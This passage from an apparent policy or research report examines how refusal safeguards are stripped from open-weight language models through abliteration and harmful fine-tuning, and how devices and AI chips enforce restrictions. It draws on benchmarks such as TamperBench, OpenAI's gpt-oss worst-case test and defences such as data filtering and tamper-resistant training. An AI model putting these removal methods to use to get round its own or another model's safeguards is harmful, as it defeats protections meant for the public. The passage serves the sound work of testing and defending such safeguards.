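Two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They considered only 14 (6%) malicious, all for adult role-play or storytelling, and judged most of the rest benign. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious. It searched later and more widely, which may explain part of the gap, but it sorted the projects automatically and nobody checked the results. The lower figure was checked more carefully, but it may be out of date.

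Underground forums provide the most direct evidence. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the criminal services on sale. One well-known criminal service, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J-6B, an early open-weight model that had no refusal training to remove. Even perfectly tamper-resistant refusals in newer models would not have affected that service.

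These listings show that criminals are interested in uncensored models and try to sell access to them. They don't show that a buyer went on to defraud anyone or break into a computer. The Financial Times test is even weaker evidence of harm, because it only showed how a modified model answered journalists' questions.

### Modified image models and child sexual abuse material

For images, the harm is much better documented. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK organisation that assesses child sexual abuse material and works to remove it from the internet. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source models as the "tool of choice" for offenders who make such material with AI. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for this purpose.

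IWF analysts have seen offenders exchange fine-tuned models on the dark web. One forum had 202 of them in December 2025, including some that imitated the appearance of identified victims. Besides removing a restriction, this kind of fine-tuning gives the model a new ability, such as producing a particular child's likeness. A maker who prevented the removal of safeguards but allowed other fine-tuning would solve only part of the problem.

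Offenders on some of these forums warn one another against hosted models, and some forums ban people who use them. They fear that a provider could keep records and identify them. Their caution fits the break-even rule, since a model on an offender's own computer can do the same things with a much lower chance of the offender being caught. It also suggests that monitoring by providers deters some offenders from using hosted models, although it may only move them to open ones.

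In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Such material causes harm even when no camera recorded the scene. Offenders have used images of real abuse to train models, and survivors describe the new images as a continuation of their abuse.

The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). IWF (2026) reported that some showed children under two.

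Part of the rise may come from better detection. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts can't see material on private computers or in encrypted exchanges. A real increase is likely because open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, but it may be larger or smaller than the figures suggest.

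These totals include all the AI-generated material that the IWF assessed, whatever tool the offender used, so they don't show how much of it came from modified models. Children had also made 420 reports in 2026 to Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images, about pictures of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered. Those reports don't separate out modified models either, because a child is unlikely to know which program produced the picture.

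Image files sometimes contain a record of the model and software that produced them, so the IWF might be able to count some images by the tool used and publish how often modified open-weight models appear. The count would miss offenders who remove these records, and they are probably the more careful ones.

There is even less evidence for text. Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs counted victims, thefts or attacks involving modified language models. A message seldom shows how it was written, so someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether it came from a modified model, a hosted one or a person.

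## Testing whether a restriction survives

A developer can learn more about a restriction by trying to remove it than by waiting for figures on harm, since nobody has counted the victims of modified language models. Testing before release is better because the developer can still act on the result.

### The order of a test

The tester first states the restriction and the harm it should prevent, because a result about one may not apply to the other. OnDefend's testers failed to take over DJI's remote controls, but the flight limits are in the aircraft, so that result doesn't show whether the limits can be removed. A language model may be restricted from answering questions about dangerous pathogens, to prevent a novice from making a biological weapon. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. A model that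 no longer refuses any questions can still fall below that level.

Next, the tester chooses the most capable attacker to plan for. A buyer or regulator learns very little from the label "tamper-resistant" unless it comes with a description of the attacker. A company that sells cheap drones might plan for a skilled hobbyist with a workshop. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) plans for a team with machine-learning expertise, its own training data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, though not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to limit their claims to well-defined attackers whom they have examined rigorously.

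The tester should also set the time, budget and access before starting, because it is tempting to stop as soon as the result looks good. The tester should have the same access as someone trying to remove the restriction will have, such as an opened drone or the full weights of an open-weight model.

Within those limits, the tester tries several ways of removing the restriction. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises research on tamper resistance for concentrating on fine-tuning with harmful examples, when someone who runs a model privately can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Similarly, testing only Tesla's signed firmware would have missed the devices that send false signals over the car's network.

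After each attempt, the tester checks whether the restriction is gone and whether the system still works. A drone that ignores no-fly zones but can't hold its position is of little use to most people who modify drones, though it may be more dangerous to other people. Finally, the tester repeats the test after updates.

### One success among 200,000 owners

The case for planning around the most capable remover is partly arithmetic. Suppose 200,000 people own a product, roughly the number of Chinese-built Model 3s and Model Ys in South Korea. Each owner independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a way to remove a restriction. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 200,000 times, or about 14%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

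1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.86, or 86%.

On average, two owners would manage to remove the restriction. It would still hold for nearly everyone else unless one of the two packaged the method for others to use, in which case removing the restriction would take little skill.

To reduce the chance of at least one success to 5%, the maker would have to cut each owner's chance to about 1 in 3.9 million. Higher sales make this harder. With two million owners and the original 1 in 100,000 chance, at least one success is practically certain.

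Real owners aren't independent. They share discoveries on forums, which makes success more likely than the calculation suggests, but they also face the same product, which can make it less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the product has no flaw anyone could find, and that otherwise each owner's chance of success is 1 in 50,000. The average owner's chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 49%. A maker will seldom know these numbers in advance, so the calculation is more useful for deciding whom the test should imitate than for predicting when a restriction will fail.

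### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test for open-weight models because earlier researchers had used different attacks and measures, making their results hard to compare. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Six involve training on harmful examples, and two involve training on harmless text, to imitate a developer who accidentally weakens the safeguards. The ninth manipulates the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights. For each combination of model and training method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They chose the trial that produced the most harmful answers among those in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test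 of general knowledge and reasoning.

An automatic judge rated each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model's worst result was above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence had worst results between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

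The limit on lost ability changed what counted as a success. Without it, the version of one Qwen model that looked most harmful would have counted, even though its score on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question had ten possible answers. That version complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its help dangerous.

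A lower score for harmful answers can also be misleading, because it doesn't always reflect stronger safeguards. After tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and a version with 8 billion weights averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

These results are strong evidence that a determined person can remove refusals from small open-weight models. There is less evidence for large models, because Hossain and colleagues tried only one or two kinds of tampering on them. The benchmark runs also don't cover models whose developers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of them.

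### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities stayed intact. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

Most safety tests of the time lacked this second stage. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing what their models could do without safeguards. Such testing matters because refusals can hide a model's abilities. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the approximate level of human experts.

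OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below High capability. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals made no difference, and most of its failures came from managing time and tools badly. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the exercises on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but probably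 not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the original models. Because the refusal training had failed the test completely, the case for release depended on what the model could do without that training.

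That case has two weaknesses. OpenAI may not have found the model's full ability, since it used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and it didn't try adding back the biology texts it had filtered out of the original training data. It also judged the release partly by how much gpt-oss added to what other open-weight models could already do. If every developer does this, a series of small advances can make open models dangerous without any single release seeming responsible. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI probably underestimated the rival models, because it didn't give them the same extra training. That would make gpt-oss's addition look larger than it was, which partly offsets these weaknesses.

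The comparison with o3 is less informative now. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology when it published the study. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues wrote that leading developers of closed models had warned that their systems might be crossing dangerous thresholds, and that open-weight models were only several months behind. The downloaded copies of gpt-oss haven't changed, but people can now use them with better tools than OpenAI's testers had. The 2025 result was reasonable evidence for a decision that year, but it is weaker evidence about what a well-funded modifier could do with the same model today.

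### Five pairs of older and newer models

If developers were getting better at protecting refusals, newer models should be harder to modify. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, reported that the standard form of abliteration worked well on older models but often failed on the latest ones, and he offered a new method that he said worked better. Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the claim independently in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, published in November 2026.

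Young compared five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer model released 9 to 23 months apart. He edited all ten with two families of methods. Direction-based methods, which include standard abliteration, suppress one or a few patterns linked to refusal. Weidmann's optimisation-based method adjusts the weights until the model handles harmful requests more like harmless ones, without looking for such a pattern. Every search had the same nominal budget and the same limit on how far the edited model could drift from the original.

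An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused. Nearly all of these prompts differed from those used in editing. In the table, a plus sign means the newer model refused more often than the older one.

| Pair (older to newer) | Before editing | After direction-based methods | After the optimisation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 points | +10.7 | +34.4 |
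| Gemma 2 27B to Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B to Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 to 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The change ranged from −1 to +37 percentage points for direction-based methods and from −26 to +34 for the optimisation-based one. Someone who studied only the OLMo pair with direction-based methods would have concluded that newer models resist editing much better. The Mistral pair would have suggested no improvement, and the optimisation-based method made the newer Gemma model look much easier to modify than the older one.

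Several of the increases also have explanations other than better resistance. The newer large Qwen model already refused 13.1 points more often before editing, so the 10.7-point difference after direction-based editing is not evidence that its refusals were harder to remove. In the Mistral pair, editing eliminated a 17.9-point lead.

The result also depended on the choice of prompts. The increase for Gemma after direction-based editing came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On those requests, the newer model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older model's, but on the 772 prompts from public collections it was 6.8 points lower.

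The results also vary by chance because the editing program searches partly at random. When Young repeated the searches for the smallest pair, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The 14.2-point increase in the table's last row disappeared in the repeats. He ran each search on the larger models only once. Under both of his methods for estimating this variation, only the OLMo increase after direction-based editing was clearly larger than chance would explain, and that result depended on using his central estimate of the variation.

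The results therefore support only the narrower claim that one newer model probably resists one family of methods better than its predecessor did. They don't establish why, because the models in each pair also differ in size, internal design and training. Five pairs are also too few to show a general trend in either direction.

### How measurements mislead

The simplest way to measure refusal is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Young compared this method with the automatic judge on 42 edited models. When the search covered only the opening of each reply, the two methods agreed almost exactly on average. For a typical model, though, they differed by 7 points in either direction, which is enough to change the verdict on a single model.

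Searching the whole reply for refusal phrases caused a different error. Many edited models answered the question but added a warning near the end, which the search counted as a refusal. For eight modified models published by other people, phrase counting gave a refusal rate of 22.9%, while the judge gave 6.4%. Lin and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases when they checked uncensored models, so they may have underestimated how often those models complied.

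A developer who tests a restriction against only one removal method can wrongly conclude that it survives. One direction-based abliteration edit left Gemma 4 refusing 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the original model's 89.3%, but the optimisation-based method reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Testing with too little effort can also make a restriction seem harder to remove than it is. Young's best version of Qwen3.8-27B still refused 14.0% of the prompts, but a version published by someone else refused only 1.4%, with little change in its general abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that one defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but none of the defences they tuned against weakened attacks kept the score below 0.82 against the full-strength attack. They also cite Casper and colleagues, who observed that researchers often claim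 their defences withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

Automatic judges make large tests practical, but they need checking. Young's main judge, WildGuard, had agreed only moderately with people in earlier research, and nobody had validated it on edited models. A second AI judge usually agreed with it, but this supports WildGuard's verdicts only if the two don't make the same mistakes. WildGuard and the OLMo models also share a developer, and the models' training data included prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The OLMo increase was 36.9 points under WildGuard and 32.3 under the second judge, so this connection probably doesn't explain the result.

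Young recommends that people review a random sample of the replies on which the judges disagree, and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. He suggests reviewing 100 disagreements for each pair of models, which would measure an error rate of about 10% to within 6 percentage points. He did not do this review, so all his refusal rates depend on the judges.

Even a correct count of refusals doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. When WildGuard hadn't labelled an answer as a refusal, another classifier rated it harmful only about three quarters of the time. In a separate study that Young cites, removing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

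Testers can also miss damage to the model. The editing tool estimates damage by measuring how much the first word, or part of a word, of the model's replies to harmless prompts has changed. Young found no correlation between this estimate and the loss of ability on five standard tests. One version of Gemma 4 stayed within the tool's limit but lost an average of 21.4 points, with a 53-point drop on a programming test. Comparing complete replies was a better guide to the damage, but a maker should also separately test the abilities that users care about.

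### When to test again

OnDefend's advice to test every firmware version applies to any device maker. For language models, Young's pairs show that a result for one release doesn't carry over to the next, even within the same family.

An open-weight model also needs retesting when a better tool for removing restrictions appears, even though its weights have not changed. The developer can then correct its claims about the model and consider the result before releasing the next one.

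Testing takes little computing time. On a single data-centre graphics processor, Young's searches on the larger models took a median of 18 minutes with direction-based methods and 81 minutes with the optimisation-based one. Repeating each search with a different random start would roughly double that time. For a company that can afford to train such a model, human review of disputed answers will probably cost more than the computing.

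## Making restrictions harder to remove

When a restriction fails a test, its maker can strengthen it by moving the enforcement somewhere the owner can't easily change, or by reducing what the owner gains from removing it. Device makers mainly move the enforcement, by building keys and checks into the hardware. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can change every part of it, so its developer has to work on what information the model contains and how it behaves after tampering.

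### How a device checks its own software

A signature on firmware is useful only if the code that checks it is genuine, because someone who can replace that code can make it accept any firmware. Verified start-up, often called secure boot, deals with this by starting from code and a key that nobody can change after manufacture.

When the device starts, the processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip. The chip also holds the manufacturer's public key, or a short fingerprint of it, often in fuses that the factory can burn only once. The key doesn't have to be secret, but the hardware must stop anyone from replacing it.

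The permanent program uses this key to check the first piece of replaceable software, called the bootloader, and stops if the signature is wrong. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the programs it starts. In a drone, these could include the flight software and the map of no-fly zones. If someone alters any of them in storage, the device will not start or will go back to an approved copy.

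Every stage has to do its check correctly. Mistakes in the early stages are the most serious, because a maker can fix the operating system with an update, but a fault in the permanent program lasts until someone replaces the chip. An attacker can also change code after the device has checked its signature, as the Bochum researchers did on a DJI drone. A stronger signature would not have stopped them. To prevent this, the maker has to block changes to code in memory or repeat the check while the device is running.

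### Blocking a return to older versions

Verified start-up alone would accept an old firmware version with a known flaw, because the maker signed that version too. This is why the Russian company that modified drones in 2017 could offer downgrades to older firmware.

Devices usually block older signed files by storing a minimum version number that the hardware can raise but never lower, for instance by burning another fuse. Each signed file contains its version number. If the minimum is 7, the device rejects version 6 even though the signature is valid.

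Raising the minimum version doesn't make anyone install version 7. An owner who declines the update keeps both the old minimum and the old flaw. Raising the minimum also hurts honest owners when an update makes their device worse, because they can no longer go back. A maker can limit that harm by raising the minimum only in updates that fix a serious flaw.

### Proving to a server what a device is running

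Verified start-up controls what a device runs but gives the maker no evidence of what is running. Remote attestation provides that evidence by letting a server check the device's software from a distance.

As the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it. A protected chip keeps a record of these fingerprints that later software can add to but not erase. When the device contacts the server, the server sends a new random number. The protected chip signs the record together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the versions it accepts. Because the number is new each time, a modified device can't pass the check by sending a copy of an earlier answer from an unmodified one.

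A server that gets the wrong answer can withhold updates, maps or paid functions. This doesn't work on a device that never contacts the server, such as a drone that flies offline. The fingerprints also describe the software as it was when it loaded, so they don't change if someone takes control of it later. And if a modifier extracts the private key from a chip, other devices can imitate that one. If every device has its own key, the maker can reject a stolen key without rejecting every device.

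### Genuine software and false signals

None of these checks would stop the devices that unlock Full Self-Driving, because the devices leave Tesla's signed software unchanged and send it false messages over the car's internal network. Similarly, a drone with unmodified firmware can fail to detect a no-fly zone if a false satellite signal causes it to miscalculate its position.

Carmakers can protect a car's internal network by having each genuine component attach a short code to its messages. Computing the code takes a secret key, which a plug-in device doesn't have, and a counter in each message prevents the device from resending old messages. This is hard to add to cars already on the road, because some of their components may lack the computing power or a safe place to store a key.

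Satellite signals come from outside the product, so the maker can't sign them with its own key. The device can compare its satellite position with readings from its motion sensors and reject a sudden jump of 50 kilometres, but a false position that drifts slowly is harder to catch.

Protected messages also complicate repairs. A replacement part must have the right key before the car accepts its messages, so an independent workshop may need the maker's help to fit a working part.

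### AI chips that report their location

American export rules limit which AI chips companies may sell to China, and smugglers try to get around them. Like a drone, a chip that has left the country is beyond its maker's control, so some American lawmakers want chips to have built-in features that help enforce the rules.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to establish where exported chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections of data centres, sworn declarations by companies, and signals from the chips. Citing MIT Technology Review, it describes signals as the hardest to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest.

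The signal method builds on remote attestation. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) describes cryptographic challenges that verify a chip's presence. A server at a known place could send the chip a random number and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Faking a closer location is therefore harder than faking a satellite position.

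A circle of 1,000 kilometres can still cover several countries, so the servers have to be fairly close to the approved sites. The method also can't locate a chip that has stopped responding. Such a chip may be broken, offline or smuggled elsewhere, and someone has to visit the site to find out which.

Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, and the chips there would pass a location check. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

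### Nvidia's objections and the state of the bill

Nvidia, which makes the chips at the centre of the debate, has objected mainly to mechanisms that could disable a chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in kill switches "single points of failure" that adversaries could exploit. It compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia also rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because the phone's owner controls whether that function is used.

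An attacker who stole the means of operating a remote off switch could shut down data centres around the world, which is a serious objection to having one. The objection has much less force against location checks, because someone who broke into a location service would learn where chips are, which is sensitive, but couldn't stop them working.

The bill mostly avoids the problem. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a draft that prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, originally wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. Infobae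 reports that he plans to propose a bill next year that would make each advanced chip verify an operating licence before connecting. If a licensing service failed, lawful chips might stop as well, so Nvidia's objection would fully apply to that bill.

The industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, and he has an interest in the bill's success.

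The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also objects to the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without first deploying it. That is a fair reply to a demand for complete proof, but it would still be sensible to begin with a limited number of sites, since a prototype run by cooperative users doesn't show how well the method works against smugglers.

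In September 2026 Nvidia and its competitor AMD were asking the Trump administration to press Congress for changes. They argued that overly broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Their argument is about whether to limit exports and has little bearing on whether location checks would enforce the limits.

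By 30 November, Nvidia had changed its position and announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* reports that Fleet Intelligence is a small program on the customer's own servers, with no built-in GPS or remote off switch. Because the customer controls the machine that does the reporting, a smuggler can leave the program out, though it may be enough to monitor a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

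Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

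### Tying a model to hardware or a server

A developer could in principle use similar hardware to protect a model. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, in which a model runs only on specific secure hardware. Another method is split deployment, in which the developer gives users part of the model and keeps the rest on its own server.

Hardware locking and split deployment are not open-weight releases in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Hardware locking requires specialised equipment that many users don't have. Split deployment slows a language model down, because its two parts have to exchange data at every step of an answer, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Casper and colleagues see both methods as possible stages before a full release, when a developer can still watch for unexpected uses and change its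 plans, but they don't consider hardware locking a general solution.

### Filtering the training data

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a fully released model.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for some of them. To save computing, they first searched for suspicious terms, then ran a classifier only on the documents the search had flagged. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

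The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), whereas fine-tuning can undo most other defences within dozens of steps. The filtered models also did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

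Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so ten thousand steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Collecting the text may be harder, though they consider it unclear how much of a barrier that is. It would probably stop a novice. A specialist who already has many relevant papers would find it much easier, but also needs the model less.

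A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper. Models increasingly use search tools, so they may be able to find the missing material themselves. A model that knows nothing about a subject might search for it badly, as people do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. Some unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge after training, did stop models from using supplied information, but only until someone tampered with the model.

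O'Brien and colleagues' filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the effect on a biology student may not show up in a general test. Filtering out hacking knowledge is harder still, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning. Filtering also doesn't help with models that are already trained.

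### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can apply tamper-resistant training to a finished model. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced an influential version, called TAR, in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, then measures how harmful the resulting model is. It uses this measurement to adjust the original weights so that the next simulated attack is less effective.

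The training has a second aim, which is to keep the model useful for ordinary work. In simplified form it minimises

*harm after the simulated attack* + λ × *loss of ordinary ability*

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. A high λ protects the model's usefulness but leaves less room for resistance, while a low one does the opposite.

With these defences, the developer has to guess what attackers will do. Casper and colleagues observe that several such defences train against only a narrow class of attacks, and suggest that a wider variety might help. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple, well-known attacks still get past defences built to withstand fine-tuning. The defences also generally made models somewhat worse at following harmless instructions.

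Defences in the TamperBench tests also looked strong against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Casper and colleagues think defences can make tampering harder but cannot make a safeguard permanent, and they leave open whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier. Further training may be unable to make some knowledge inaccessible once a model has learned it, which is one reason to prefer filtering the training data when there is still time.

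### Giving false answers after tampering

Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues list several problems with this, including changes that spread to related facts and methods that don't scale to large amounts of knowledge. A model that always gives the false information can also mislead people who haven't tampered with it.

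In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) tries to confine false answers to tampered models. The released model should refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones as before. If someone suppresses its refusals by abliteration, it should produce fluent, confident instructions with an error in a critical detail, so that person can't tell which answers to trust.

To achieve this, Russinovich trains the model while simulating abliteration. The training rewards false answers only in the simulated, tampered state, and separate objectives keep the normal state close to the original. A harmless experiment on one model shows that the two states can behave differently. When trained this way, the model produced a meaningless marker phrase in 0.55% of replies before abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the rates were 78.31% before and 0.14% afterwards.

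Russinovich then tested the false answers on eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets for effectiveness and usefulness. In those seven, 51% to 90% of the answers after abliteration contained an error that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in unprotected models after the same treatment. Because the unprotected models also made such errors, the increase measures the defence better than the total does.

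Repeating a request can recover some correct information. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich obtained a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts on one model, and recovered considerably more from some other models. When an attacker could also check individual details, the figure for the first model rose to 41.7%. The defence isn't meant to stop someone who has reliable information from elsewhere, and it has no effect on jailbreak prompts that leave the weights unchanged. It also fails if an unprotected version of the same model is public, so it can't protect models already released without it. All these results come from Russinovich, who designed the defence, and earlier defences have often done worse when other people tested them.

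The main objection is that people also remove refusals for legitimate reasons. An emergency planner might use a modified model because the original refuses questions about toxic chemicals, and then act on a false answer about safe handling. Other users may not know that their model has been modified, because they reach it through a chatbot or download it from someone who has repackaged it. Some of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues studied offered medical advice, where a confident mistake can kill. Russinovich limited the false answers to hazardous requests, but these are often hard to distinguish from questions about safety.

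A false answer can also be dangerous. Changing one quantity or temperature may make a weapon fail, or it may cause an explosion that injures the neighbours. Russinovich acknowledges that designing errors that fail safely is an unsolved problem, and that safe deployment would require closer control over the false content.

The developer could reduce the deception by announcing it. The defence could still work, because a modifier who knows that many answers are wrong still doesn't know which ones. A public warning would help careful professionals, though it might never reach the users of a repackaged copy. The developer would also have to give outside safety testers a version of the model without this defence. Otherwise, testers who strip the refusals might receive wrong answers and underestimate the model's knowledge.

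### Choosing between the options

Some ways of making restrictions harder to remove mostly cost the maker money, while others make the product less useful or prevent owners from repairing or adapting it.

| Option | Cost to the maker | Lost usefulness | Effect on repair or adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified start-up with a minimum version | Low for each device, but the maker has to design it in before sale | Little in normal use | Owners can't install their own software or go back to an older version |
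| Remote proof of software | Individual keys and a server to check them | Functions that depend on it need a connection | The server may reject a device after an unapproved repair |
| Protected messages between components | More capable parts, and keys to manage | Little | Replacement parts need the right keys |
| Location checks on AI chips | Servers near approved sites, plus inspections | Little, unless a later law lets the check disable chips | Operators may have to register chips again after moving them |
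| Filtered training data | Under 1% of training compute in *Deep Ignorance*, but mistakes may mean retraining | Some harmless knowledge of the filtered subject | Users can still fine-tune the model for other work |
| Tamper-resistant training | Extra training against simulated attacks | Some ability to follow instructions | May interfere with legitimate fine-tuning |
| False answers after tampering | A separate set of false answers for each model | Little before tampering | Legitimate modifiers may get dangerous errors |

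Raising the cost of removing restrictions also achieves more when a modifier has to open every device than when everyone can use one unrestricted copy of a model. Suppose a new defence raises the cost of removing a model's restrictions from $10 to $10,000, and 10,000 people download the result. The defence has added about $1 per user. It may still stop someone who wants to modify a model privately and can't spend $10,000, but it will hardly affect the supply of unrestricted copies of a popular model if one well-funded modifier is willing to share.

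For an open-weight model, filtering the training data is therefore the best first choice when the dangerous subject is narrow and the developer hasn't yet trained the model. Even a modified copy then lacks most of the dangerous knowledge, and anyone who wants to restore it has to find the missing text. For a device, the cheapest improvement depends on how people are removing the restriction. Verified start-up would help a drone maker a lot if its customers install altered firmware, but Tesla would gain more from protecting the messages on its cars' internal network.

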